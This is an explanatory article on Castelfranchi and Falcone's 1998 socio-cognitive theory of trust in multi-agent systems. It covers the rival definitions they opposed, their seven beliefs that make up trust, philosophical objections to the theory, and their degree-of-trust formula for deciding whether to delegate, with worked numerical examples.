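# Castelfranchi and Falcone's "Principles of Trust for MAS" (1998)

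## The paper and the accounts of trust it opposed

*Principles of Trust for MAS* (1998), by Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, is a conference paper on what it means for one agent to trust another. "MAS" stands for multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous programs, robots or people interact, each with its own goals. Both men worked at the Institute of Psychology of Italy's National Research Council, in Rome. The paper appeared on pages 72 to 79 of the proceedings of the International Conference on Multi-Agent Systems (ICMAS'98), held in Paris from 3 to 7 July 1998.

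According to their abstract, Castelfranchi and Falcone explain why trust matters for agents, then define it as both a mental state and a social attitude and relation. They identify the beliefs and goals that make up trust and connect them to the mental state behind delegation. Next they explain why trusting is a bet and carries risk. They move from the simplest case, reliance on objects and tools, to social trust, which rests on morality and reputation. Finally, they derive a numerical "degree of trust" from its mental ingredients and use it to model the decision whether to delegate to another agent.

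### Delegation among agents

The theory applies to trustors that are cognitive agents, meaning they have explicit beliefs and goals and act on them. People are cognitive agents, and so are many of the programs that artificial intelligence researchers were building in the 1990s. These programs stored a model of the world, goals and intentions, and used these to choose their actions.

Such an agent delegates when it includes another agent's action in its own plan. A purchasing program that schedules a factory's work around a supplier's Friday delivery has delegated the delivery. The other agent does not have to agree, or even know. Someone who sees a stranger flag down a bus and boards behind them has delegated the flagging. The plan fails if the other agent does not act, so the first agent must have some mental state that makes this risk acceptable. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) call trust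 "the mental counter-part of delegation" in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*.

When one team wrote every program in a system, it could make the agents reliable and had little need for a theory of trust. No single team could do this in open systems, which agents with different owners can join. In their survey *Trust in multi-agent systems*, Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004) describe trust as a fundamental concern in large open systems. Electronic commerce made the problem practical, because software agents were going to buy, sell and negotiate for people who had never met. Cryptography could protect the messages, but Falcone and Sadighi Firozabadi (1999) pointed out in *The challenge of trust* that a secure channel has very little to do with whether information about a trading partner's finances is reliable.

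Their article reports on a workshop about deception, fraud and trust in agent societies, which Castelfranchi, Falcone, Babak Sadighi Firozabadi and Yao-Hua Tan organised in Minneapolis on 9 May 1998, two months before the Paris conference. The speakers did not share a definition of trust, and several used the word while working on different problems. Robert Demolombe presented a logic of trust in information sources, with separate definitions for trusting a source to be sincere (it believes what it says) and trusting it to be credible (what it believes is true). Sadighi Firozabadi and Jones argued that a lie succeeds only if the victim already trusts the liar. Sycara and He described software agents that verify identities by public-key cryptography, and Rea discussed what a trusted third party could do for online trade beyond checking keys. Elofson reported experiments in which people were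 more willing to trust an expert's judgement after a program had set out the expert's decision rules.

Castelfranchi and Falcone also gave a talk there on the same theory as the Paris paper. Some participants objected that people do not trust the agents to whom they delegate, but want a contract to protect them. According to Falcone and Sadighi Firozabadi, the speakers answered that a contract only shifts the trust. The trustor now trusts an authority to monitor and punish, and trusts the other party to perform out of honesty, or out of respect for or fear of that authority. Trust therefore becomes a more complicated relation among three parties.

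### What Marsh had already done

Four years before Castelfranchi and Falcone's paper, Marsh's doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994), set out a formalism for trust that a programmer could build into an artificial agent. Marsh complained that multi-agent researchers took honesty for granted, and quoted Rosenschein, who in describing a 1985 model called it "absolutely essential" that the agents "are known to be trustworthy". Marsh argued that this assumption might be good enough in a laboratory, but that outside it some agents would be malicious.

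In the thesis, an agent has a numerical value for its general trust in another agent and a separate value for its trust in that agent in a particular situation, which depends partly on the situation's importance and utility. The agent cooperates if its trust exceeds a "cooperation threshold", which depends partly on the risk and on how competent the other agent seems. By 1998 Marsh had also implemented the model and run experiments in a simulated world called the PlayGround, where simple trusting agents met one another and sometimes met agents that cooperated at random.

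Earlier computational work expressed trust as a number but did not explain what the number measured. In Marsh's scheme, the other agent's competence helps to set the threshold for cooperation. Castelfranchi and Falcone instead make the belief in competence part of trust itself, alongside beliefs about what the other agent intends, and compute the number from the strength of those beliefs. In 2000 they complained that other people's ways of quantifying trust were "quite ad hoc and arbitrary" because no real definition stood behind them. They did not name Marsh or include his thesis in their references. Their contribution to the computational study of trust was therefore the narrower one of basing the number on a psychological account of trust.

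### Trust as a dangerous bet: Deutsch

The accounts they argued against came mostly from outside computing. The oldest is by the psychologist Morton Deutsch, who in 1958 defined trust in an event as an expectation that leads a person to act in a way that stands to lose them more if the expectation fails than it would gain them if it comes true. Deutsch later illustrated the idea with a story, which Marsh retells. A king has thrown his daughter's suitor into a pit with two exits, with a tiger behind one and a beautiful lady behind the other. The princess discreetly points to one, and the suitor takes it at once, although she might rather see him dead than with another woman.

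Deutsch also stated a condition for making such a choice. Write V⁺ for the value of the good outcome and V⁻ for the size of the bad one, with V⁻ greater than V⁺, and write P⁺ and P⁻ for the probabilities that the person assigns to them. The person will trust if

V⁺ × P⁺ > V⁻ × P⁻ + K

where K is a "security level" that differs from one individual to another. Take someone who could gain 10 or lose 30, with a K of 2. If one of the two outcomes must occur, trusting requires 10P⁺ > 30(1 − P⁺) + 2, so this person will trust only when P⁺ is above 0.8.

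Castelfranchi and Falcone accept that a trustor is always vulnerable, but they reject the requirement that the possible loss exceed the gain. They trace this requirement to the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A player who cooperates and is betrayed ends up worse off than one who never cooperated. Much ordinary reliance does not have this structure. Even a small risk takes some trust, and a larger risk takes more, so they see no reason why trust should exist only when the possible loss exceeds the gain. In their view, the decision to delegate is all-or-nothing, but trust is not. They also object that Deutsch leaves out the trustor's evaluation of the other party, and so gives no reason for the trustor's expectation.

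The objection to the loss requirement is sound, but Marsh had already called the requirement too strict, citing earlier authors who wrote only that the loss is "sometimes" greater than the gain. Castelfranchi and Falcone also charge that Deutsch puts trust outside rational decision, which seems unfair. It can be rational to risk losing 30 to gain 10 if the chance of success is high enough, and Deutsch's inequality specifies how high that chance must be.

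### Trust as a probability: Gambetta

The sociologist Diego Gambetta closed a 1988 collection of essays on trust with a definition that many later writers adopted. He defined trust as a particular level of subjective probability, which is the trustor's own estimate of how likely another agent is to perform some action. The trustor makes this estimate before being able to monitor the action, and in a situation where the action affects what the trustor should do. For Gambetta, calling someone trustworthy implies that this probability is high enough for us to consider cooperating with them.

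This definition is convenient for a programmer because it makes trust a number between 0 and 1. It also drops Deutsch's condition on losses. Gambetta writes that when we say we trust someone, we "implicitly" mean that the probability is high enough. Castelfranchi and Falcone ask what, in that case, we mean explicitly.

Castelfranchi and Falcone also object to a definition they found in Gambetta's book and in his later work with Michael Bacharach, which says that a person trusts someone to do something only if her trust gives him a selfish reason not to do it. They reply that two partners who share a goal and carry out a joint plan have no such conflict of interest and still rely on each other. Being trusted may even give the trustee a reason to perform, such as the chance to show what he can do.

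### Trust as a superfluous word: Williamson

If trust is a probability, why keep the word? The economist Oliver Williamson concluded that, for commerce at least, we should not. The argument is in Williamson (1993), *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization*. (Castelfranchi and Falcone cite Williamson's 1985 book for it, but sentences they quote are those of the 1993 article.)

One of Williamson's cases comes from the sociologist James Coleman, and Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, goes through it in detail. A Norwegian shipowner needed money to pay for repairs at an Amsterdam yard. He telephoned Hambros, a merchant bank in London, and the manager of its Norwegian department lent him £200,000 with no contract and no paperwork. Coleman called this trust, and then explained it as a bet. A rational person places the bet if

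p / (1 − p) > L / G

where p is the chance of winning, L the amount at stake and G the possible gain. A bank that could lose £200,000 and hoped to make £10,000 (a figure invented for the illustration) would need odds of repayment better than 20 to 1. Williamson accepted the explanation and threw out the label. The bank lent because it knew the shipowner better than other lenders did and had the best prospect of future business with him; to bring in trust "merely muddies the waters". Williamson kept the word for relations between family, friends and lovers, where people do not calculate in this way.

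In another of Coleman's cases, a noncommercial one, a girl accepts a young man's company and so risks being assaulted. Williamson denied that this case shows trust either. On his reading, the girl miscalculated or could not think of a polite refusal in time.

### The reply of 2000

Castelfranchi and Falcone agree with Williamson that if trust is only subjective probability, the notion is "redundant, useless and even misleading", but they reject that premise. A subjective probability, they argue, follows from what a person believes about the world and about the other agent, and is not "a magic and arbitrary number". A theory that starts from the number therefore leaves out the beliefs that produced it.

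They rewrite the case of the girl to make the point. Suppose that her anxious father, Mr Brown, also has a son at the same school as the young man. Mr Brown will ask his son about the young man's education, character and morals, but not about his artistic talent or the colour of his car. Nor will he ask for the probability that the young man will assault the girl. A theory of trust should explain why the young man's education, character and morals matter to the father's estimate while his talent and car do not, and a bare probability cannot explain this.

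The same gap appears when someone wants to change the probability. Promises, friendship, training, norms and contracts can all make a person more likely to perform. An economist can translate some of these into rewards and penalties, but Castelfranchi and Falcone answer that the translation does not show how learning of a norm gives someone a new goal. It also leaves out ability, since training a contractor raises the chance of success without changing the contractor's incentives.

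This is a good argument against reducing trust to a probability, but it is less clear whether it answers Williamson. He could accept everything said about Mr Brown and still describe him as collecting evidence for a calculation. The Hambros manager had done the same, and Williamson himself explained the loan partly by the manager's knowledge of the shipowner. The example shows that the probability estimate has grounds, but not that those grounds should be called trust.

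Cohen states this difficulty in general form, without discussing Castelfranchi and Falcone. What trust is and why someone comes to trust are separate questions. If trust is a favourable expectation on which a person acts after weighing the risk, it remains a calculated risk however the expectation arose, even if the banker relied only on intuition. Pointing to where the expectation came from therefore does not answer Williamson. Cohen instead defines trust as reliance on another person's commitment, which distinguishes it from a bet. A drawback of this definition is that someone who insists on an enforceable contract is, to that extent, not trusting. Castelfranchi and Falcone had taken the opposite view in Minneapolis, where they counted reliance on a contract as another kind of trust.

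Castelfranchi and Falcone can answer Cohen's point by saying that trust is the structure of beliefs and that the probability is merely derived from it. "Trust" then refers to something that "risk" does not, and the word is useful if the structure predicts behaviour that the probability alone does not. They claim that it does. An excellent trustee with a nearly impossible task may have the same chance of success as a doubtful trustee with an easy one, yet a person might delegate one task and not the other. If people do choose differently in such pairs when the stakes are the same, Williamson's calculation is missing something even in commerce. But Castelfranchi and Falcone say only that this might happen, given different heuristics or personalities, and they report no experiment in which it did. As it stands, their reply defeats the broad claim Williamson made when discussing the girl, that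 talk of trust adds nothing to the explanation of risky choices, but not his narrower claim about bankers and shipowners.

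## Trust as a set of beliefs about another agent

Castelfranchi and Falcone treat trust as a structure of beliefs, and their definition starts from a goal. In 2000 they described trust as a mental attitude that an agent x, the trustor, has towards y, the trustee. The attitude concerns an action that y is to perform and a goal, which is a state of the world that x wants and that the action would produce. The trustor has to be a cognitive agent, because an agent that wanted nothing would have no stake in what y did. The trustee needs neither beliefs nor goals, so it can be an object such as a ladder.

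In *Trust Theory* (2010), a book that reproduces the 1998 paper and expands its theory, Castelfranchi and Falcone discuss Sandro Castaldo's word count of 72 definitions of trust from the 1960s to the 1990s, most of them from management and marketing. Words for expectation occur 24 times and words for belief 23 times, but words for competence only 7 times. Castelfranchi and Falcone complain that these definitions often ignore the trustor's goal or leave it unstated. They think an expectation without a goal is only a forecast. For example, someone who expects a colleague to be late again, and dreads it, does not trust the colleague to be late.

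### The seven beliefs

Suppose Anna must send a client a report by Friday and asks her colleague Ben to write the last chapter. The action is writing the chapter, and the goal is a finished report by Friday. According to Castelfranchi and Falcone's 2000 list, Anna's trust in Ben involves seven beliefs.

Four of these beliefs could be about any trustee. Anna believes that Ben is able to write the chapter (the competence belief) and that he actually will (the disposition belief). She also believes that she depends on him (the dependence belief). Her dependence is strong if she cannot finish without Ben, perhaps because only he has the data. It is weak if she could write the chapter herself but thinks it better to leave it to him. She also believes that the report will be finished on Friday thanks to Ben (the fulfilment belief). All four still make sense if the trustee is the office printer.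 Anna can believe that it is able to print the report, that it will do so, that she needs it to, and that the client will get a paper copy as a result.

The other three beliefs require a trustee with a mind. Anna believes that Ben has decided to write the chapter and intends to do it (willingness). She believes that his intention will last, because he has no serious conflict about the work and does not change his mind often (persistence). She also believes that Ben knows he can do it (self-confidence). Willingness and persistence support the disposition belief when the trustee is a person. Ben will not write the chapter unless he intends to, so Anna cannot predict that he will write it without some idea of his state of mind.

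Taking the beliefs away one at a time leaves a series of attitudes that resemble trust:

| Belief that Anna lacks | What she thinks instead | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Ben will write the chapter, and write it badly | Confidence in his diligence |
| Disposition | Ben could write it well but will not | Respect for his ability |
| Dependence | It would be better to write it herself | A good opinion of Ben that she has no reason to act on |
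| Fulfilment | Ben will do his part, but another chapter will be late | Trust in Ben, without trust that the report will be finished |
| Willingness | Ben has not decided whether to do it | Respect for his ability, and hope |
| Persistence | Ben means it today and will drop it by Thursday | Belief in his sincerity |
| Self-confidence | Ben can do it but doubts that he can | Shaky trust, and a wish to reassure him |

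The seven beliefs are not independent conditions. If Anna thinks that Ben does not intend to write the chapter, she can hardly believe that he will write it, so she loses the disposition belief when she loses the willingness belief. She infers the fulfilment belief from her other beliefs and from what she thinks of the circumstances. The dependence belief is as much about her own position as about Ben. Castelfranchi and Falcone say that trust *in* y seems to consist of the competence and disposition beliefs. Trust *that* something will happen needs no trustee and is a confident expectation of something one wants, such as dry weather for a picnic.

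Self-confidence is the least justified belief on the list. Castelfranchi and Falcone say only that it is "difficult" to trust people who do not trust themselves, and they give self-confidence no separate term when they quantify the beliefs. Anna might well trust a nervous colleague who has always completed the work. Ben's self-doubt matters mainly because it might make him give up, which the persistence belief already covers.

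The list also changed over the years. In the abstract of *Principles of Trust for MAS*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) name no individual beliefs but promise special attention to evaluations and expectations. The core of the later list fits that emphasis, since the competence belief is an evaluation of y and the disposition belief is an expectation about y. In *What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?*, Massimo Durante (2010) restates the model from the pair's writings of 2007 and 2008. This version makes self-confidence part of competence and adds motivation, meaning the reasons that could lead the trustee to adopt the trustor's goal, such as friendship, altruism or reciprocity. The 2000 list includes no belief about why Ben intends to write the chapter, which is an important omission.

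### Attitude, decision and act

So far Anna has only held opinions. In ordinary speech, "trust" can also mean deciding to rely on someone, or actually doing so, and Castelfranchi and Falcone treat these meanings in their book as layers of one notion. The bottom layer is the attitude, which consists of evaluations and expectations. It can lead to a decision to rely on the trustee, then to the act of relying, and then to the social relation that the act creates.

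Anna can have the attitude without making the decision. She may think Ben entirely reliable and still write the chapter herself, because a bad report would lose the client and she will not take even a small risk. She can also make the decision without performing the act, if she chooses Ben on Tuesday but finds on Wednesday that he has gone home ill. She delegates the chapter and exposes herself to his failure only when she hands over her notes and turns to other work.

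The distinction removes some disagreements between definitions, because a writer who calls trust a belief and one who calls it a willingness to be vulnerable may be describing different layers. But it does not settle how closely the layers must match. Durante imagines a mother who fears that her daughter cannot do a task but loves her and would like to let her try. If the mother gives her the task, Durante counts this as trust, and says that the mother has postponed her judgement of her daughter's reliability without discarding it. By the list from 2000, the mother's belief in her daughter's competence is weak, so she has decided to trust her while having little of the attitude of trust.

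### Internal and external trust

Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish between *internal* trust, which concerns the trustee's own abilities and motives, and *external* trust, which concerns whether the trustee will have the opportunity and resources to act and whether anything will interfere. Anna's worries about Ben himself are a matter of internal trust, while her worries about the office server are a matter of external trust. She needs both kinds of trust before she can believe that the report will be finished.

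Anna can address the two worries differently. If she doubts the server, she can arrange a backup. If she doubts Ben, she can remind him what the client is worth to the firm or send him last year's report as a model.

Each kind of trust can make up for a lack of the other. A trustor can delegate to someone she trusts less if the circumstances are safe, and she can accept worse circumstances and less monitoring if she trusts the trustee strongly. But the two kinds are not sharply separated, because part of trusting Ben is believing that he would notice a failing server and find a way round it. This belief counts as internal trust even though the obstacle is external.

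Castelfranchi and Falcone, as they had in Minneapolis, count reliance on contracts and surveillance as another kind of trust. Durante draws the line elsewhere, using the example of a producer and a band. The producer can have the band sign a contract, which brings compensation if they fail to appear. She can also make them mime to a recording, which guarantees a concert even if they are in no state to play. Durante says that both measures rest on distrust, although a contract also needs trust in the authority that enforces it. But if the producer and the band want to show that the band is great live, neither measure is enough, and they have to trust each member to play well. The example fits the older definition better than Durante's contrast suggests, because trust is always for a goal, and miming secures the goal of a concert but makes the goal of a live one impossible.

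### From tools to morality

The later beliefs show what changes as Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998) move from trust in tools to social trust based on morality and reputation. Trusting a printer takes the four general beliefs, while trusting Ben also takes beliefs about his intentions.

Castelfranchi and Falcone describe a stronger form of social trust in their 2001 chapter *Social Trust: A Cognitive Approach*, in a passage quoted by the research project InterPARES Trust. Here the trustor feels that the other person is benevolent, or intends to adopt the trustor's goals and interests, and so feels that the other will do no harm. Ben now writes his chapter because Anna needs it, not merely because he happens to be writing it anyway. In their 2010 book, Castelfranchi and Falcone call reliance on this kind of help "genuine" trust, and they also recognise a trust that relies on the other's morality.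 If Anna thinks that Ben keeps his word on principle, she has a reason to expect him to stick to his intention even in a busy week.

Reputation, by contrast, is a source of beliefs. Castelfranchi and Falcone listed it in 2000 alongside direct experience, observation, reasoning and social stereotypes. Anna might learn from Ben's previous manager that he is skilled or honest. She can also learn from other people's experience that a printer jams, so reputation does not by itself distinguish social trust from trust in tools. Benevolence and morality distinguish the two, because a printer has neither.

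### Is this trust or only reliance?

Many philosophers would say that most of this is not trust. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. In one example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours use his regular habits as a clock. If Kant sleeps in one day, they may be disappointed, but he has not let them down or betrayed them. In another, somebody has poisoned food in the local shop. Customers may have to keep shopping there, and may rely on new security guards to frighten poisoners away, but they no longer trust the people around them. For Baier, to trust someone is to depend on their good will. The trustor accepts that the other person could do harm through ill will or a lack of good will, but does not expect it.

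Castelfranchi and Falcone's account partly explains the case of Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his daily walk. They can rely on him as they would on a church clock, holding only the beliefs that apply to a tool, without considering his intentions. Someone who has an appointment with Kant does have to consider them. But a neighbour who believed that Kant firmly intended to take his walk would hold all seven beliefs, even though Kant would still owe that neighbour nothing.

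Blackmail is a harder case for Castelfranchi and Falcone. Baier includes blackmailers among people who depend on others' reactions without trusting them. A blackmailer wants money and depends on the victim for it. He believes that the victim can pay, knows he can, intends to and will not waver, and he expects to receive the money. He therefore holds every belief on the 2000 list, so by that definition he trusts the victim to pay. Few people would call this trust, and the blackmailer would have no right to feel betrayed if the victim went to the police.

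In the 2010 book, Castelfranchi and Falcone answer this kind of objection by rejecting prescriptive definitions of trust, including the view that the only true trust is moral and personal, "the one that can be betrayed". They treat moral trust as one important type of trust between people. Ordinary usage supports their broad definition, since people do speak of trusting a rope or a rusty old car. But a broad definition needs a way to distinguish the narrower kind, and the seven beliefs don't provide one, since the blackmailer holds them all. The distinction has to come from a belief about the trustee's motive. The 2001 chapter includes such a belief (benevolence), as does Durante's restatement ("motivation"). Baier's objection therefore shows that the list from 2000 is too short to describe the trust that people can betray, but not that the theory is wrong.

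Good will may not be the right thing to add. In *Demoralising Trust*, Matthew Bennett reviews the debate that followed Baier and points out that we trust colleagues to do a good job without depending on their moral qualities. Patients trust doctors to give an honest diagnosis, and a doctor too concerned with being kind might hide bad news. Counting on someone's good will may also not be enough for trust, since a confidence trickster counts on the victim's good nature but is exploiting the victim, not trusting them.

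Bennett proposes that a trustor expects the other person to act out of a commitment to an action, a goal, a project, a value or other people. This is close to the willingness and persistence beliefs, but the trustor also believes that the commitment is what will motivate the trustee. For example, Anna can trust Ben because he cares about doing his job properly, whatever he feels about her. Bennett also argues that trust can fail without anyone having done wrong, and that the disappointment can hurt as much as betrayal. If so, a readiness to feel betrayed is an unreliable test of whether somebody was trusting.

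Baier raises a further difficulty about the goal. A person who walks into lonely library stacks, glances at the strangers there and carries on is trusting them, but not in order to get anything from them, so Baier concludes that trusting need not have a purpose. In their book, Castelfranchi and Falcone call this *passive* trust, the expectation that y will do no harm, so that x need not watch y or take precautions. This could be described as trust for the goal of staying safe, but the strangers have no task, and the person has probably not formed any explicit belief about their intentions. Castelfranchi and Falcone accept that much trust is routine or merely felt, with its ingredients only tacit, and they offer the explicit beliefs as an ideal case for analysis. This concession is sensible, but it means the list describes planned delegation better than everyday trust.

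### Trust in artificial agents

The dispute matters in practice for multi-agent systems, where the trustee is often a program. If trust requires good will or the possibility of betrayal, people and programs can rely on a program but cannot trust it. Castelfranchi and Falcone's definition allows them to trust it. In the 2010 book, Castelfranchi and Falcone require only that the trustee be able to cause some effect by its behaviour. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2020), in *Trust*, still argue that trust applies to instruments and technologies as well as to persons.

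Durante reaches a similar conclusion but works through the objections one by one. The first is that programs ought to be predictable. Durante quotes the computer ethicists Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, who want artificial agents to be "boringly predictable", and replies that complete predictability would leave no risk and so no need for trust. Complete predictability is also impossible in a system whose agents keep adapting to one another. Another objection is that a program merely follows rules and has no autonomy. Durante answers that this depends on the observer. A programmer who can read the code sees rules, while a user who cannot sees something that learns and chooses.

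Other objections are that a program does not repent after a failure and does not fear punishment. Durante suggests that a third party could record the program's failures and make them known to everyone who deals with it, which would serve the same purpose as a public admission. A sanction could lower the program's recorded success rate until the system stopped it from acting. These are workable ways of managing unreliable programs, and they give the next trustor better evidence, but they would not satisfy someone who thinks that trust depends on the trustee's moral response, because they do not make the program sorry. Durante also rejects the idea that trust needs physical contact, arguing that people value such contact mainly as a guarantee that an encounter is real.

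Durante's positive case is weaker. He lists the standard features of software agents and finds them "fairly compatible" with the beliefs in the socio-cognitive model, but some of the matches are only verbal. A software agent's "persistence" is its ability to keep its internal state during and after a task, whereas Ben's persistence is the stability of his intention. A software agent's "benevolence" is its tendency to do everything the task requires without being distracted. A blackmailer's victim who pays promptly and in full is benevolent in that sense. A user can therefore have good grounds for the competence and disposition beliefs about such a program, and so trust it in Castelfranchi and Falcone's broad sense, without any grounds to think that it wishes the user well.

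## Degree of trust and the decision to delegate

A trustor is rarely certain of all the beliefs that make up trust. Anna may be almost sure that Ben can write her chapter, but less sure that he will see it through. Castelfranchi and Falcone promised a "principled quantification" of trust in their 1998 abstract, and in 2000 they gave this formula:

degree of trust = credibility of opportunity × credibility of ability × credibility that y will do it

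Each term is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly x holds one belief. Opportunity is the belief that circumstances will allow y to perform the action and so bring about the goal. Ability is the competence belief, and the last term is the disposition belief. When y is a cognitive agent, the last term is itself a product:

credibility that y will do it = credibility of intention × credibility of persistence

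A printer has no intentions, so a single number is enough to describe its disposition. Castelfranchi and Falcone assume that the credibility values are independent.

Suppose, using invented figures, that Anna's values are 0.9 for opportunity, 0.8 for Ben's ability, 0.9 for his intention and 0.9 for his persistence. Her degree of trust is then about 0.58. Leaving out opportunity gives her internal trust in Ben, about 0.65. The formula therefore measures more than her opinion of him. If the office server becomes less reliable, her degree of trust in Ben falls even though she thinks no worse of him.

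Multiplication makes sense when success requires every condition to hold. If any factor is zero, the product is zero, so willingness cannot make up for a complete lack of ability. The product is also never larger than its smallest factor, and several fairly strong beliefs can produce rather weak trust. For example, four values of 0.9 give only 0.66.

### Comparing two bets

Castelfranchi and Falcone call trust a bet because x commits herself before she knows what y will do. If Ben fails, Anna has no chapter, and she has lost the time she spent briefing him, the chance to ask somebody else, and perhaps some of her reputation with the client. They add that a person who does not delegate does not run this risk. But Anna might also write a bad chapter herself, so she has to compare the two risks.

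In 2000 Castelfranchi and Falcone stated their decision rule in words. Trust is sufficient when the risk that x accepts in case of failure is smaller than the utility she expects in case of success. They say that the full equation is more complex, because it also covers other possible delegations and actions, and for this they refer to their workshop paper *The Dynamics of Trust* (1999). In the standard terms of expected utility, x should delegate if

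D × S + (1 − D) × F > V

where D is the degree of trust, S is the value to x of a successful delegation, F is the value of a failed one (usually negative), and V is the expected value of her best alternative.

Suppose that a good chapter from Ben is worth 10 to Anna and a failure is worth −5. If she writes it herself, she has a 0.7 chance of success, but success is worth only 7 because the work takes up her week. Failure is worth −3.

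| Option | Chance of success | Value of success | Value of failure | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate to Ben, persistence 0.9 | 0.58 | +10 | −5 | 3.7 |
| Delegate to Ben, persistence 1 | 0.65 | +10 | −5 | 4.7 |
| Write it herself | 0.70 | +7 | −3 | 4.0 |

At first Anna should write the chapter herself. Under the rule in words she would delegate, because the expected gain from Ben (5.8) is well above the expected loss (2.1), so comparing the alternatives changes her decision. If Ben then clears his diary and convinces her that he will certainly finish what he starts, delegating becomes the better choice.

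With these payoffs, the two options are equally good when Anna's degree of trust is 0.6. Her trust can be anywhere above or below that, but she must either hand over the chapter or keep it, which is why Castelfranchi and Falcone call only the decision all-or-nothing. They also use this point to argue that trusting is not always irrational, asking how trust could ever be "insufficient" if it were. Anna does have intermediate options, such as giving Ben half the chapter or checking his draft on Wednesday, but she still has to take or reject each one.

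The dependence belief affects the decision through V, the value of the alternative, and not through the product. If only Ben has the data, Anna cannot write the chapter, and her alternative is to send the client nothing. If sending nothing is worth 0, she needs a degree of trust of only one third, so she should delegate to Ben, whom she trusts to degree 0.58. Her opinion of Ben has not changed, but she can accept a less reliable trustee because she has no good alternative. Dependence should stay out of the product, since otherwise Anna's need would make Ben look more reliable than he is. Weak dependence could not be included anyway, because Anna needs the comparison to establish it.

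### Personal thresholds and unacceptable damage

Two people with the same beliefs and payoffs may still decide differently. Castelfranchi and Falcone explain this by a personal tendency to accept or avoid risk. Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Transitivity in Trust* (2010) represents this tendency as a threshold that the degree of trust must exceed, so trust of 0.6 is just enough for someone whose threshold is 0.55. To keep the model simple, they make the threshold depend only on the trustor's character, such as prudence or recklessness, and leave out the value of the goal. An agent built this way would demand the same reliability from someone posting a birthday card as from someone writing a report for an important client. The expected-utility comparison avoids this because the degree of trust it requires depends on the stakes.

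Castelfranchi and Falcone also propose an "acceptable damage" threshold. Some losses may be so bad that x should refuse to risk them, however unlikely they are and however large the possible gain. Suppose a purchasing program can delegate a deal that has a 0.999 chance of earning 1,000 and a 0.001 chance of losing 100,000. The expected value is a gain of 899, but a damage limit of 50,000 would still rule out the deal. Ordinary expected utility cannot reproduce this rule if the loss is finite, because a small enough probability always makes the expected loss smaller than the expected gain.

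They recommend such thresholds for artificial as well as human decision makers, and a fixed limit is sensible for a program that spends its owner's money. As a general rule, though, it is too strict. It would forbid Anna to drive to her client, because any car journey might kill her. It is also no help when every option, including doing nothing, could lead to an intolerable loss. Ignoring very small probabilities would loosen the rule, but the threshold would then depend on probability, and it was introduced to avoid that.

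### Too much trust and too little

The formula does not distinguish justified from unjustified beliefs. Castelfranchi and Falcone call the unjustified part of trust "faith", and it raises the degree of trust as much as good evidence does. For them, a decision to trust is rational only if the beliefs behind it are well grounded and the degree of trust is high enough for the risk. Someone who has seen a method work many times may rationally trust it without knowing why it works.

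Over-confidence can come from a mistaken opinion of the trustee. If Anna puts Ben's persistence at 1 when it is 0.6, she expects delegation to be worth 4.7, but it is worth 0.8. Even if she judges Ben correctly, she can be over-confident by accepting too much risk or deciding before she knows enough. Castelfranchi and Falcone expect over-confident trustors to check too rarely, discover problems late, and leave choices to trustees who cannot make them well.

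Too much caution also causes problems. The trustor misses good partners and waits for more proof than she needs. She may check so often that she gets in the way, or specify the task so closely that the trustee cannot use his own intelligence and local knowledge. Confusingly, Castelfranchi and Falcone count one kind of caution as "too much trust", where a trustor collects more evidence in the trustee's favour than the decision requires, though they say this is not over-confidence.

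Under Castelfranchi and Falcone's economic rule for collecting evidence, the trustor should stop when more evidence would improve her decision by less than it costs. Suppose Anna's 0.9 for persistence means a 90% chance that Ben always finishes his work and a 10% chance that he never does, and that his previous manager knows which. If she telephones the manager first, she can delegate if Ben always finishes, for an expected value of 4.7, and write the chapter herself if he never does, for 4.0. This gives her about 4.65 on average, compared with 4.0 without the call, so she should telephone if the call costs her less than 0.65.

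### The double meaning of credibility

Now suppose everyone, including Anna, knows that Ben drops one job in ten for no predictable reason. She still puts his persistence at 0.9, and her degree of trust is still 0.58, but the manager can tell her nothing new, so there is no point in calling. She cannot tell from the 0.9 that goes into the formula whether to look for more evidence.

The difficulty comes from Castelfranchi and Falcone's definition of credibility, which they say expresses "both the subjective probability of the fact and trust in the belief". These are different quantities. Anna may think there is a 0.8 chance that Ben can write the chapter because she has read ten of his reports, or because she has glanced at his CV. In the second case, she has less reason to trust her estimate.

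If she lowers the figure to 0.7 because her evidence is thin, the decision rule treats the missing 0.1 as an additional chance that Ben is incompetent. An unknown colleague then gets the same score as one she knows to be mediocre. If she does not lower the figure, the formula leaves out her trust in the belief. In 2010 Falcone and Castelfranchi acknowledged the distinction, describing the trustor's certainty about an evaluation as a belief about a belief. They set it aside, arguing that it could be treated as part of the evaluation. But their rule about when to stop collecting evidence requires the certainty and the evaluation to be separate.

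### What multiplication assumes

The assumption of independence can change Anna's decision. She puts Ben's ability at 0.8 and the chance that he will do the work at 0.81, but these figures do not determine the chance that he is both able and willing. If the people who could write such a chapter are mostly the same people who would finish it, that chance may be as high as 0.8. If the ablest people tend to be overcommitted, it may be as low as 0.61. After multiplying by 0.9 for opportunity, her degree of trust could lie between 0.55 and 0.72, a range that includes her break-even point of 0.6.

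Anna can instead estimate each factor assuming that the earlier ones hold. She would ask how likely Ben is to intend the work if he has the opportunity and the ability, and then how likely he is to persist if he also intends it. The product of these conditional probabilities is correct whether or not the factors are independent. Persistence has to be estimated this way anyway, since nobody can persist in an intention he does not have. But the trustor has to know how the trustee's qualities are related, and an artificial agent may have no data about that.

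In *Transitivity in Trust*, Falcone and Castelfranchi still describe competence and willingness as "quite independent", because a willing person may be incompetent and an expert may be unreliable. Such cases show that a person can have one quality without the other, but not that the two are statistically unrelated. In the same paper, they write that being trusted can increase the trustee's commitment, effort and attention, and sometimes even his ability. If Ben would certainly finish the chapter once Anna had shown confidence in him, the right value for his persistence is 1, even if he would be less reliable otherwise. Anna therefore has to estimate how Ben will behave after she delegates to him.

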